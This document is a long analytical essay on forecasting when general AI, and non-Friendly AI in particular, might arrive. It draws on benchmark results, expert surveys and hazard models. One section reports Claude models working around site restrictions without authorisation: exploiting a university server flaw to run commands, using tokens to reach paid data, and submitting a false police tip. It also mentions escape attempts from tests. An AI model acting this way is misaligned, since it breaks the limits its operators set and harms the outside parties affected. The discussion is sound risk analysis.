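But several of the companies that made the models larger were openly seeking general AI. OpenAI's stated purpose is to make AGI, which its charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes scaling up pretraining as the dominant approach in AGI research from 2019 to 2024. These companies could not say which abilities the next model would have, but they built it because they expected new ones, so general AI that emerged this way would not be an accident.

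The transformer, the design behind these models, did come from a narrow project. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper mainly about machine translation, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model about a year later. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, since people trying to build general AI took up the accidental discovery long before it could have led to general AI by itself.

The more recent gains look less accidental than the early ones, since a company that pays for thousands of programming exercises expects its model to learn to program. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and a computer can check the answers exactly. It is expensive to gather the knowledge and build the checkers, so companies start with the fields where they expect a return.

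### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A team with a narrow aim could far overshoot it before anyone noticed if abilities appear without warning, but should see them coming if they grow smoothly. Researchers have argued about which happens since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Under their test, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), the ability to perform a task from a prompt, without further training, is emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance after that. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply.

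Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps may be a mirage produced by the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the marker accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
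|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column could rise steadily over several generations of models while the right-hand one stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing marking schemes. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models' scores improved smoothly.

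Zhengxiao Du and colleagues then compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On several tests, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and improved after that. They also tried smoother scoring, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

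Other researchers attribute the jumps to a single skill. *Large Language Models and Emergence* reports their argument that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt, and that training them to follow instructions helps further. Many abilities might then seem to appear at about the same time because they all depend on understanding the task in the prompt.

Whether models gain new abilities suddenly was still disputed in 2025 and 2026. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in the words that small models produce, which don't show up in standard loss curves. If large models behave the same way, a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes, though a shift in vocabulary is very different from a new ability to do arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the question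 as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues have the better explanation for many of the early examples, but it doesn't help forecasters much. Predicting an ability their way requires someone to choose the task in advance and score it with partial credit, and nobody does that for abilities nobody has thought of. The definition of general AI is also all-or-nothing, since a system that can do half of all cognitive tasks doesn't meet it. If general AI required passing a test in each of ten kinds of work, the table would apply again. Raising a system's chance of passing each test from 80% to 95% would raise its chance of being general from 11% to 60%. General AI could therefore seem to arrive suddenly even if every underlying skill had improved steadily.

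### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a measured ability can go from almost nothing to the maximum. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. It puts an AI into small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games at the first attempt. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it scores the number of moves as well as success:

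score for a level = (human moves / AI moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the human baseline can't raise the total above 100%.

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Then the scores took off:

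| Model | Date of result | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates come from ARC Prize's list of results. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports how much the second set-up changed the July result. Comparing July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% therefore mixes an improvement in the models with a change of test. In the standard set-up, the best score still rose very fast, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% for Claude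 Fable 5.2 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The scoring rule exaggerates the speed somewhat, because squaring turns a doubling in efficiency into a fourfold rise in the score. But the testers stop a model after five times the usual human number of moves, so a model that finished every level just inside the limit would score about 4%. The models that scored below 1% failed to finish almost every level, so they needed real improvement to score well.

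In July, the blogger Alberto extended the line on the chart and concluded in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would reach the top by the end of the year. OpenAI reached it in September with the more generous set-up. But nobody had a rising line to extend in the spring, when new models were still scoring less than half a per cent.

The Foundation had published the format and 25 sample games, and offered prizes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than it when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Whether Anthropic aimed at the benchmark or at better reasoning in general, it was deliberately trying to produce a more capable model.

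The result also falls short of general AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a "step-function change" in ability but doesn't claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. Astra's rise took place on a widely watched test, but on the accidental route an ability could rise just as fast with no benchmark to record it.

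### Agents that become general together

General AI that nobody set out to build is most likely to arise in a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth divides up the work and writes the summary. Standard protocols let agents from different owners find one another and trade services. If such a network could eventually do anything that people routinely do, it would be general even though none of its agents was.

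The change might be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces better software for assigning tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models the sudden case mathematically. An operator who improves only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of the messages can cause the whole population to suddenly start working in coordination. The individual agents don't change, so a laboratory that tested them one at a time would find nothing new. The quality of the agents still matters, because crude ones can support only a simple division of labour, such as a coder and a reviewer.

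Yudkowsky's argument applies here too. The companies that want general AI have the strongest models and can run many copies of them, so they have good reason to try better coordination first. If a company succeeds inside its own data centre, it is the developer. An open network would have to offer something that no company can assemble, perhaps specialised tools and private data that their owners will rent out but not sell. As single models improve, there are also fewer tasks that need a network. The case for one was stronger in December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only programming tasks that took people less than three hours.

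The date would depend partly on how fast businesses adopt agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while agents are expensive to set up and connect, and to become dense very quickly if common standards remove most of that cost. The date would also depend on how one counts the people in the network. A network that sets its own goals but hires a human expert for narrow jobs meets their definition only in a weaker sense.

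To recognise a patchwork AGI, they suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They concede that there may be no clear moment of arrival, in which case observers could report only a trend.

### Recognising it afterwards

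Even a single system with a known owner can be hard to recognise as general AI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

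OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most paid work, but that definition doesn't settle whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in the launch materials. Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of automating a whole workflow. Those scores could be consistent with meeting the definition or falling well short of it, depending on how people would do on the same tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AGI claims, was impressed but expected plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

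OpenAI once had a reason to settle on a test for AGI, because reaching AGI had consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a report that Brockman was asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI and replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger. Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term.

As with the LEAP panel's vote, a system may be general for years before most experts agree that it is. If experts decided in 2030 that Astra had been general AI all along, a forecaster who had predicted 2026 and one who had predicted 2030 could both claim to be right. The delay could be longer with an accidental system, because the people running it would have no reason to test for general ability.

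### Why this route is the hardest to date

A forecaster can't estimate how far along the accidental route to general AI is, because it has no project to count and no announced start. For deliberate projects, an outsider can count the AI companies and estimate how much computing power a government has, and evaluators can visit a laboratory and measure its progress, as METR did. Turchin cites Yudkowsky's 2017 view that there may be no good signs of general AI of any kind until two years before it arrives.

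Because there is no test for whether general AI has arrived, an accidental one may already exist where nobody has looked. Forecasters who lower their estimate after each year in which none is found, as in Davidson's method, should therefore lower it by less for accidental general AI.

They also have to choose a rule for what counts as accidental, and that choice affects the answer more than any evidence does. The table uses the same rough overall forecast as for companies and governments, and assumes that general AI comes eventually. Each row's dates assume that the first general AI is accidental under that row's rule.

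| What makes it an accident | Chance that the first general AI qualifies | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who supplied an essential part was seeking general AI | well under 1% | too uncertain to give | too uncertain to give |
| The people in charge of the final system were not seeking it | about 3% | end of 2031 | after 2040 |
| The builders had not specified the decisive abilities | about 62% | late 2027 | 2032 |

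The outcome in the top row is so unlikely because almost any capable network of agents would run on models from companies that want general AI. In the middle row, which follows the rule used here for "nobody on purpose", accidents account for 0.5% of arrivals by the end of 2030, 3% in the 2030s and 6% after that. These shares are judgements, which start low because companies' deliberate efforts are far ahead now and rise because a long delay would give ordinary businesses time to connect many more agents.

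The bottom row adds three-quarters of the cases in which a company is first, on the guess that nobody would have specified its model's decisive abilities. Its dates are early because most of its cases come from the company route. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give accidents a 3% or a 62% chance, depending on whether they count these cases as accidents.

A ban on deliberate work would raise accidents' share even under the middle rule. In the earlier example with constant hazards, accidents had a hazard of 0.005 a year out of a total of 0.08, or a 6.25% chance of coming first. Suppose a treaty cut the hazards of companies, governments and universities by nine-tenths and left accidents alone. Accidents would then make up 40% of a total of 0.0125. If the ban also halved the hazard of accidents, because networks of agents could no longer draw on better models each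 year, their share would still be 25%.

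## How likely the first general AI is to be non-Friendly

The dates so far are for general AI of any kind, but the Less Wrong reader asked only about the non-Friendly kind. Estimating when that might arrive also requires, for each type of developer, the probability q that its system is non-Friendly, given that it is the first general AI. Hardly anybody has estimated q. Survey organisers usually ask how likely a bad outcome is, and that probability is related to q but not the same.

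### Adding the last factor

Multiplying each type's cumulative incidence F_k(t), its chance of being first by time t, by q_k gives the probability that it gets there by then with a non-Friendly system. Adding up the types gives the total:

N(t) = q_1 F_1(t) + q_2 F_2(t) + … + q_n F_n(t)

Take the earlier example with constant hazards adding up to 0.08 a year, and some invented values of q:

| First developer | Chance of ever being first | q | Chance of being first with a non-Friendly AI |
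|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 62.5% | 0.4 | 25.0% |
| Government | 25% | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| University | 6.25% | 0.3 | 1.9% |
| Nobody on purpose | 6.25% | 0.8 | 5.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.4% |

The chance that a general AI of any kind exists reaches 10% after 1.3 years, 50% after 8.7 years and 90% after 28.8 years. The chance that the first one has arrived and is non-Friendly reaches 10% after 3.2 years and 25% after 10.4 years. It never passes 44.4%, so it has no 50% or 90% date. Assuming that the first general AI is non-Friendly gives the same dates as for general AI of any kind.

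These figures assume that q stays the same. If q instead starts at 0.9 for every developer and falls by about 5% a year as safety research improves, the first general AI has a 55% chance of being non-Friendly. Its median arrival date is 5.3 years away if it is non-Friendly and about 15 years away if it is Friendly.

A non-Friendly AI could also arrive second. The reader asked only how soon one might be developed, so this case counts too. If a Friendly AI prevented anybody from building another, the chance that a non-Friendly AI would ever be built would be 44.4%. If it let everybody continue at the same rates, the hazard for non-Friendly AI would be 0.0355 a year, and somebody would eventually build one, with a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 65. The two assumptions give similar probabilities in the early years.

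### The AGI-09 survey

The closest thing to a set of estimates broken down by developer comes from a 2009 survey. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the survey, which covered 21 people who attended a conference on general AI in Washington that March. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked at independent AI organisations or technology firms, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. The questionnaire had a more respectable basis than most in this field. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (Baum, 2010), the team adapted it mainly from one that climate scientists had used to collect expert judgements about aerosols.

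Participants in the AGI-09 survey estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a human), doing as well as a child in third grade, producing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing humans. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020, 2040 and 2075 as the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the Turing test. Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, but they agreed on little else about the order. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superiority to pass the test. Elhefnawy (2010) counted fifteen people on the published chart who expected a machine to pass the test by the 2040s, and nine who thought superhuman AI would never come.

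The surveyors also asked how much sooner the milestones would arrive if general AI research received $100 billion a year, though a typing error changed this to $1 billion on some forms. The estimated dates moved by only a few years. Many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several expected so much money to slow progress because researchers would turn to fundraising and administration. They preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure. Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts were probably sincere, because the participants themselves would have received the money.

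The last part of the survey comes closest to estimating q. Participants estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit. Four people gave more than 60% in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers. The other seventeen thought the developer made a difference but disagreed about which was most dangerous. Several worried mainly about the AI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

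So most of these researchers would have agreed with the Less Wrong reader that it matters who builds general AI first. But the survey can't supply the values of q, because it had only 21 participants and a machine could pass a Turing test without being general. The three scenarios also leave out accidents, and they include universities only as contributors to open-source projects.

The results of a later survey seem more optimistic. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that about 85% of 60 participants at the 2011 conference in the same series believed general AI would be beneficial. But the survey had only two questions, and someone who put the chance of disaster at 30% could still honestly have answered "beneficial".

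### Is non-Friendly the default?

Yudkowsky's organisation held that a general AI would be non-Friendly unless somebody took great care to make it otherwise. Ben Goertzel, one of the surveyors and a builder of general AI himself, complained that he couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere in its writings, so he reconstructed one. In Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), it goes roughly as follows:

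1. Somebody builds an advanced general AI without a design that is provably Friendly.
2. It probably improves itself very fast and becomes superhuman before anybody can correct it.
3. Human values are complex and fragile, in the sense that leaving out a small part can ruin the rest.
4. The great majority of possible minds don't share those values closely enough to keep people happy, or to keep them at all.
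5. The superhuman AI is therefore probably one of that majority.

Goertzel accepts that the conclusion follows, but rejects the premises. The step from 4 to 5 also needs more support, because developers don't pick a mind at random from all the possible ones. A company that trains its system on human writing and rewards it for good behaviour is searching a small subset of possible minds, and the share of bad minds in that subset might be much lower or not lower at all. The argument is stronger if training leaves the AI's goals unclear to its makers, because they then can't tell which mind they have picked.

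If the argument is right, the date for non-Friendly AI is nearly the same as the date for general AI. The table uses the same total hazard of 0.08 a year, with one value of q for everybody.

| q | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 years | 8.7 years | 28.8 years |
| 0.95 | 1.4 years | 9.3 years | 36.8 years |
| 0.7 | 1.9 years | 15.7 years | never |
| 0.4 | 3.6 years | never | never |

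The early dates depend much less on q than the late ones do. Someone who thinks the default argument is nearly certain and someone who gives it a 40% chance would set their 10% dates only about two years apart.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) compares early views on how likely the first general AI is to be non-Friendly. Hugo de Garis thought Friendly AI was practically impossible, since people rarely change their lives for the sake of less intelligent creatures. Mark Waser thought it was practically inevitable, because greater intelligence tends to bring greater cooperation. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals unchanged, and that designers had to plan for this.

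Waser's side of the argument also came up in the comments on Goertzel's essay, where readers argued over whether a clever AI would rather trade with people than get rid of them. The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to favour trade, because even a machine that is better than us at everything can gain by leaving us the jobs at which we are least bad. But the principle compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and other readers pointed out that a powerful machine could instead take the resources people use. Suppose a person produces two units a day, using land and energy with which the machine could make fifty. The machine would get at most two units a day by trading with that person, and fifty by taking the land and energy. It might also lose more by dealing with such slow partners than it gains from the trade.

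Some researchers still hold the default view. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the death of everybody on Earth the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that this one is too vague to test. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI's attempt to make a pandemic virus would more likely fail than work, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Both are good objections to a forecast of extinction, but they are weaker against the claim that the first general AI will be non-Friendly, because an AI could have the wrong goals and still fail to make a virus.

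### The case for building it in the open

Goertzel and Pitt don't believe anyone can guarantee a Friendly AI. A proof would need advances in several branches of mathematics, a formal definition of goodness, which moral philosophers have failed to produce, and probably a formal description of the physical world. They aim for a system that is "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, which means a q well below 0.5 in the notation used here.

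Goertzel and Pitt think an open project is probably the better way to reach Friendly AI, though they admit they can't show this rigorously. More people can find the flaws in public code and in the theory behind it. They also distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everybody. In their view, secrecy is poor protection because somebody may seize the project by force, corrupt its leaders or persuade a member to defect. The obvious danger of openness is that terrorists could copy the code and use it for their own ends. Goertzel and Pitt reply that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists have made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups are seldom good at advanced engineering.

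That reply is less convincing now that open models are released as finished products. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues the opposite, that any guardrails on a general AI would be effectively gone once it was widely released. If a company published a Friendly AI and a stranger retrained it into a non-Friendly one four days later, the first general AI would have been Friendly, but the first non-Friendly one would have arrived within the week. Openness could therefore lower q for the first general AI while bringing forward the date of the first non-Friendly one.

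Goertzel and Pitt also wanted general AI soon. They feared that if it was delayed, computers and tools would improve until people with no interest in ethics could build it by brute force. They therefore expected q, the probability that the first general AI is non-Friendly, to rise with time, whereas anybody who expects safety research to catch up believes q will fall. Goertzel and Pitt opposed bans for a similar reason: if countries broke a ban in secret, the work would shift towards the least scrupulous ones.

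They could be right about q and still wrong about bans, as the earlier example of a ban shows. Cutting the hazards of companies, governments and universities by nine-tenths, while leaving accidents alone, raises q, the chance that the first general AI is non-Friendly, from 44% to 57%. But it lowers the chance of a non-Friendly AI being first within twenty years from 35% to 13%, because general AI of either kind is likely to arrive much later.

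### What researchers say about bad outcomes

AI Impacts has collected far more answers about outcomes than anyone else. It asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Sandkühler and colleagues report that in 2023 the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean 9%. In that survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad one.

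The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Over the same fourteen months, the even-odds date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. The 2023 respondents therefore expected HLMI much sooner but did not, on the whole, expect it to be more dangerous. This is some evidence that AI researchers, at least, do not believe q falls steeply with time, although the 2023 sample was several times larger.

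Each participant also answered one of three questions about extinction. In the general version, they estimated the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version named a particular cause, people's inability to control advanced AI. Of those who saw it, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general question. The narrower wording should have received lower answers, because anything that fits it also fits the general one. As with tasks and occupations, naming something specific seems to have changed the answers.

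The estimates depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. Before the speakers began, the audience at the Harvard event gave an average of 50.5% for a slightly modified form of the general question. At the other extreme, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces results from a December 2024 survey of researchers, with a median of 10% and lower and upper quartiles of 1% and 25%.

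### Why a bad outcome is a different measure

None of these percentages is an estimate of q. A non-Friendly AI may do no great harm, for instance if its owners switch it off in time, and a Friendly AI may still bring disaster if two governments go to war over who gets it. The two measures are related by:

P(bad) = q × P(bad if non-Friendly) + (1 − q) × P(bad if Friendly)

If a Friendly AI never leads to an extremely bad outcome, the AI Impacts median of 5% for such an outcome, taken at face value, is compatible with almost any view of how likely the first general AI is to be non-Friendly. If half of all non-Friendly AIs would lead to one, q is 10%. If one in ten would, q is 50%, and if one in twenty would, q is 100%. Soares and the median respondent might even agree about q and disagree entirely about what a non-Friendly AI would lead to.

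Estimates are higher when "bad" is defined more broadly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the paper on Müller and Bostrom's survey, gives a 31% probability of an outcome that is either "bad" or "extremely bad". That could include mass unemployment even if the AI does just what its designers intended.

Much of the harm that experts expect from AI doesn't require general AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk late in 2025. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Environmental damage was among the risks that worried them most, and it depends little on an AI's goals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimates when a similar event might happen. The median expert put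 the chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 at 62% and, if it happens, the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these gives about a 31% chance by 2035. Superforecasters, who gave extinction such a low probability, put the chance of a major harm by 2050 at 70%. Both groups most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

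The researchers' views on how hard it is to design good goals may be better evidence about q than their views on outcomes. AI Impacts summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Somebody who thinks the problem is real and unusually hard should not assign a very low q to a developer in a hurry. But AI Impacts didn't ask for the probability that the first developer fails to solve it.

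L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align AI systems with human values, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. This figure already accounts for the chance that sufficiently powerful AI doesn't arrive by then. If, for example, such AI has a 70% chance of arriving within the decade, the chance of extinction given its arrival must be above 14%. Since a Friendly AI would hardly wipe people out, q should be at least about that high, and could be far higher.

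### Claude's unintended actions

Evidence from real systems began to accumulate in 2026. On 9 October, Anthropic described four types of unintended behaviour by its Claude models on other organisations' websites, including some run by US government agencies. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the company's assessment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the individual cases.

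In one incident, Claude Mythos Preview got an error message from a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's code, discovered a flaw in the code, and ran commands on the university's machine to finish its calculation. In other incidents, models used access tokens to reach data that normally costs money. Anthropic calls most of this persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

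In the case that made headlines, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip saying that the sender remembered someone matching the description nearby, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and did not mean to deceive anybody.

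These models had no grand plan, and in the university's case the goal was only to finish the assigned sum. The incidents are still relevant to q, because the default argument doesn't require malice. A system that treats a barrier as part of the problem to be solved is doing on a small scale what Omohundro expected of advanced AI. Anthropic tries hard to give Claude good values, so the incidents are also evidence that a developer can try and only partly succeed. The model sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't notice it until 28 September. A company might be similarly slow to discover that its first general AI is non-Friendly.

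However, Anthropic found the cases by looking for them, told the organisations affected and cut off live internet access during its evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic had already built a classifier, after more serious incidents in the summer, that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test before it takes effect. Such defences make a disaster less likely, but they don't make the AI any more Friendly, because blocking an action doesn't change the goal behind it. Outsiders also can't calculate a rate from a handful of cases without knowing how many millions of tasks the models completed without incident.

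The incidents should therefore raise an estimate of q for companies somewhat. Suppose a reader starts at 40% and thinks such incidents had a 95% chance of occurring by now if the first company to succeed will build a non-Friendly AI. The reader gives them a 70% chance otherwise, since early models may misbehave even if their makers later solve the problem. The estimate should then rise to about 48%.

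### Dating dangerous AI directly

With the rough overall forecast used for the other routes, which puts general AI at 40% by the end of 2030 and 70% by the end of 2040, the choice of q gives these results:

| q for every developer | First general AI is non-Friendly and here by end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 14% | 2034 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% | end of 2028 |
| 0.9 | 36% | 63% | early 2028 |

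The evidence doesn't rule out any of the three rows. If general AI arrives early, the lower two seem more reasonable, because the top one requires developers to solve a problem that most researchers call unusually hard, and they would have only a few years to do it.

Turchin tried to avoid the problem by estimating when AI will become dangerous. He defines "Dangerous AI" as any AI capable of causing a global catastrophe. It could be a general AI that wins most conflicts with people, a system that helps somebody make weapons of mass destruction, or a state that runs its weapons and surveillance through AI. He estimates that the probability of Dangerous AI reaches 10% before 2030. Reviewers for the journal Futures, which published the first version of his paper in 2019, advised him to remove the specific dates in case they encouraged governments to pursue AI. He restored them in 2021.

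Turchin suggests planning for the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 5%, because safety measures that are ready only by the median date would come too late in half the cases.

His 10% date rests on five kinds of evidence: the growth of computing power, the improvement of neural networks, surveys of experts, historical growth curves that reach infinity around 2030, and an argument from the timing of our own existence. The last argument assumes that the number of people thinking about AI doubles every five to ten years, so about half of everyone who thinks about AI before it arrives lives during the final doubling. Somebody thinking about it now should therefore expect AI in roughly a decade. But somebody using the same reasoning in 1975 would also have expected AI in roughly a decade.

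The surveys are better evidence, but they are about human-level AI. Turchin reads them as giving an almost 15% chance of human-level AI before 2030. He assumes that such an AI is dangerous as soon as it exists, which again sets q to 1 without an argument. He concedes that the AI might take years to become a dangerous superintelligence, and that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals might gain little from killing people.

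Turchin's definition has the advantage that the date matches what most people are afraid of, because Dangerous AI can arrive before general AI and a harmless general AI doesn't count. But the definition can't be used to answer the question from 2009. A perfectly obedient narrow program that designs a virus for a terrorist would be Dangerous AI in his sense, even if nobody had built a general AI, Friendly or otherwise.

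## How accurate past forecasts have been

Almost every date given so far rests partly on judgement. Nobody can yet check those dates against the arrival of general AI, but many of the same groups have forecast smaller events, some of which have now happened.

### Scoring intervals and probabilities

The simplest check on 80% intervals is to count how many contain the true value. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast that year's AI progress and let them add an 80% interval to seven of their answers. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

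| Forecast for the end of 2025 | 80% intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 146 | 87.0% |
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 149 | 86.6% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 127 | 85.8% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 130 | 70.0% |
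| Three AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Of the 906 intervals, 702, or 77%, contained the outcome. That rate suggests excellent calibration, but it is weaker evidence than 906 separate tests would give, because everybody was forecasting the same seven numbers. For example, 47 intervals missed because revenue grew faster than most people expected.

Calibration also isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, for yes-or-no questions, depends both on calibration and on telling likely events from unlikely ones:

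Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three happened, so the score is (0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that somebody would get by always saying 50%.

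Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If they believe an event has probability q but state p, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

### Why one date is not a test

General AI will arrive for the first time only once, so its arrival date can't show whether any forecaster is calibrated. In 2009, Vassar gave it slightly less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrives in 2029, he may have misjudged the odds, or a one-in-ten event may have happened. A forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by 2030 would still have done better than one who gave it almost none.

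Showing that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow takes many more events. Out of 25 independent outcomes, a forecaster should expect 20 to fall inside well-calibrated 80% intervals, but only 15 if the intervals actually contain 60% of outcomes. Chance typically shifts either count by about two, so fewer than about 25 outcomes would seldom be enough to tell the two cases apart.

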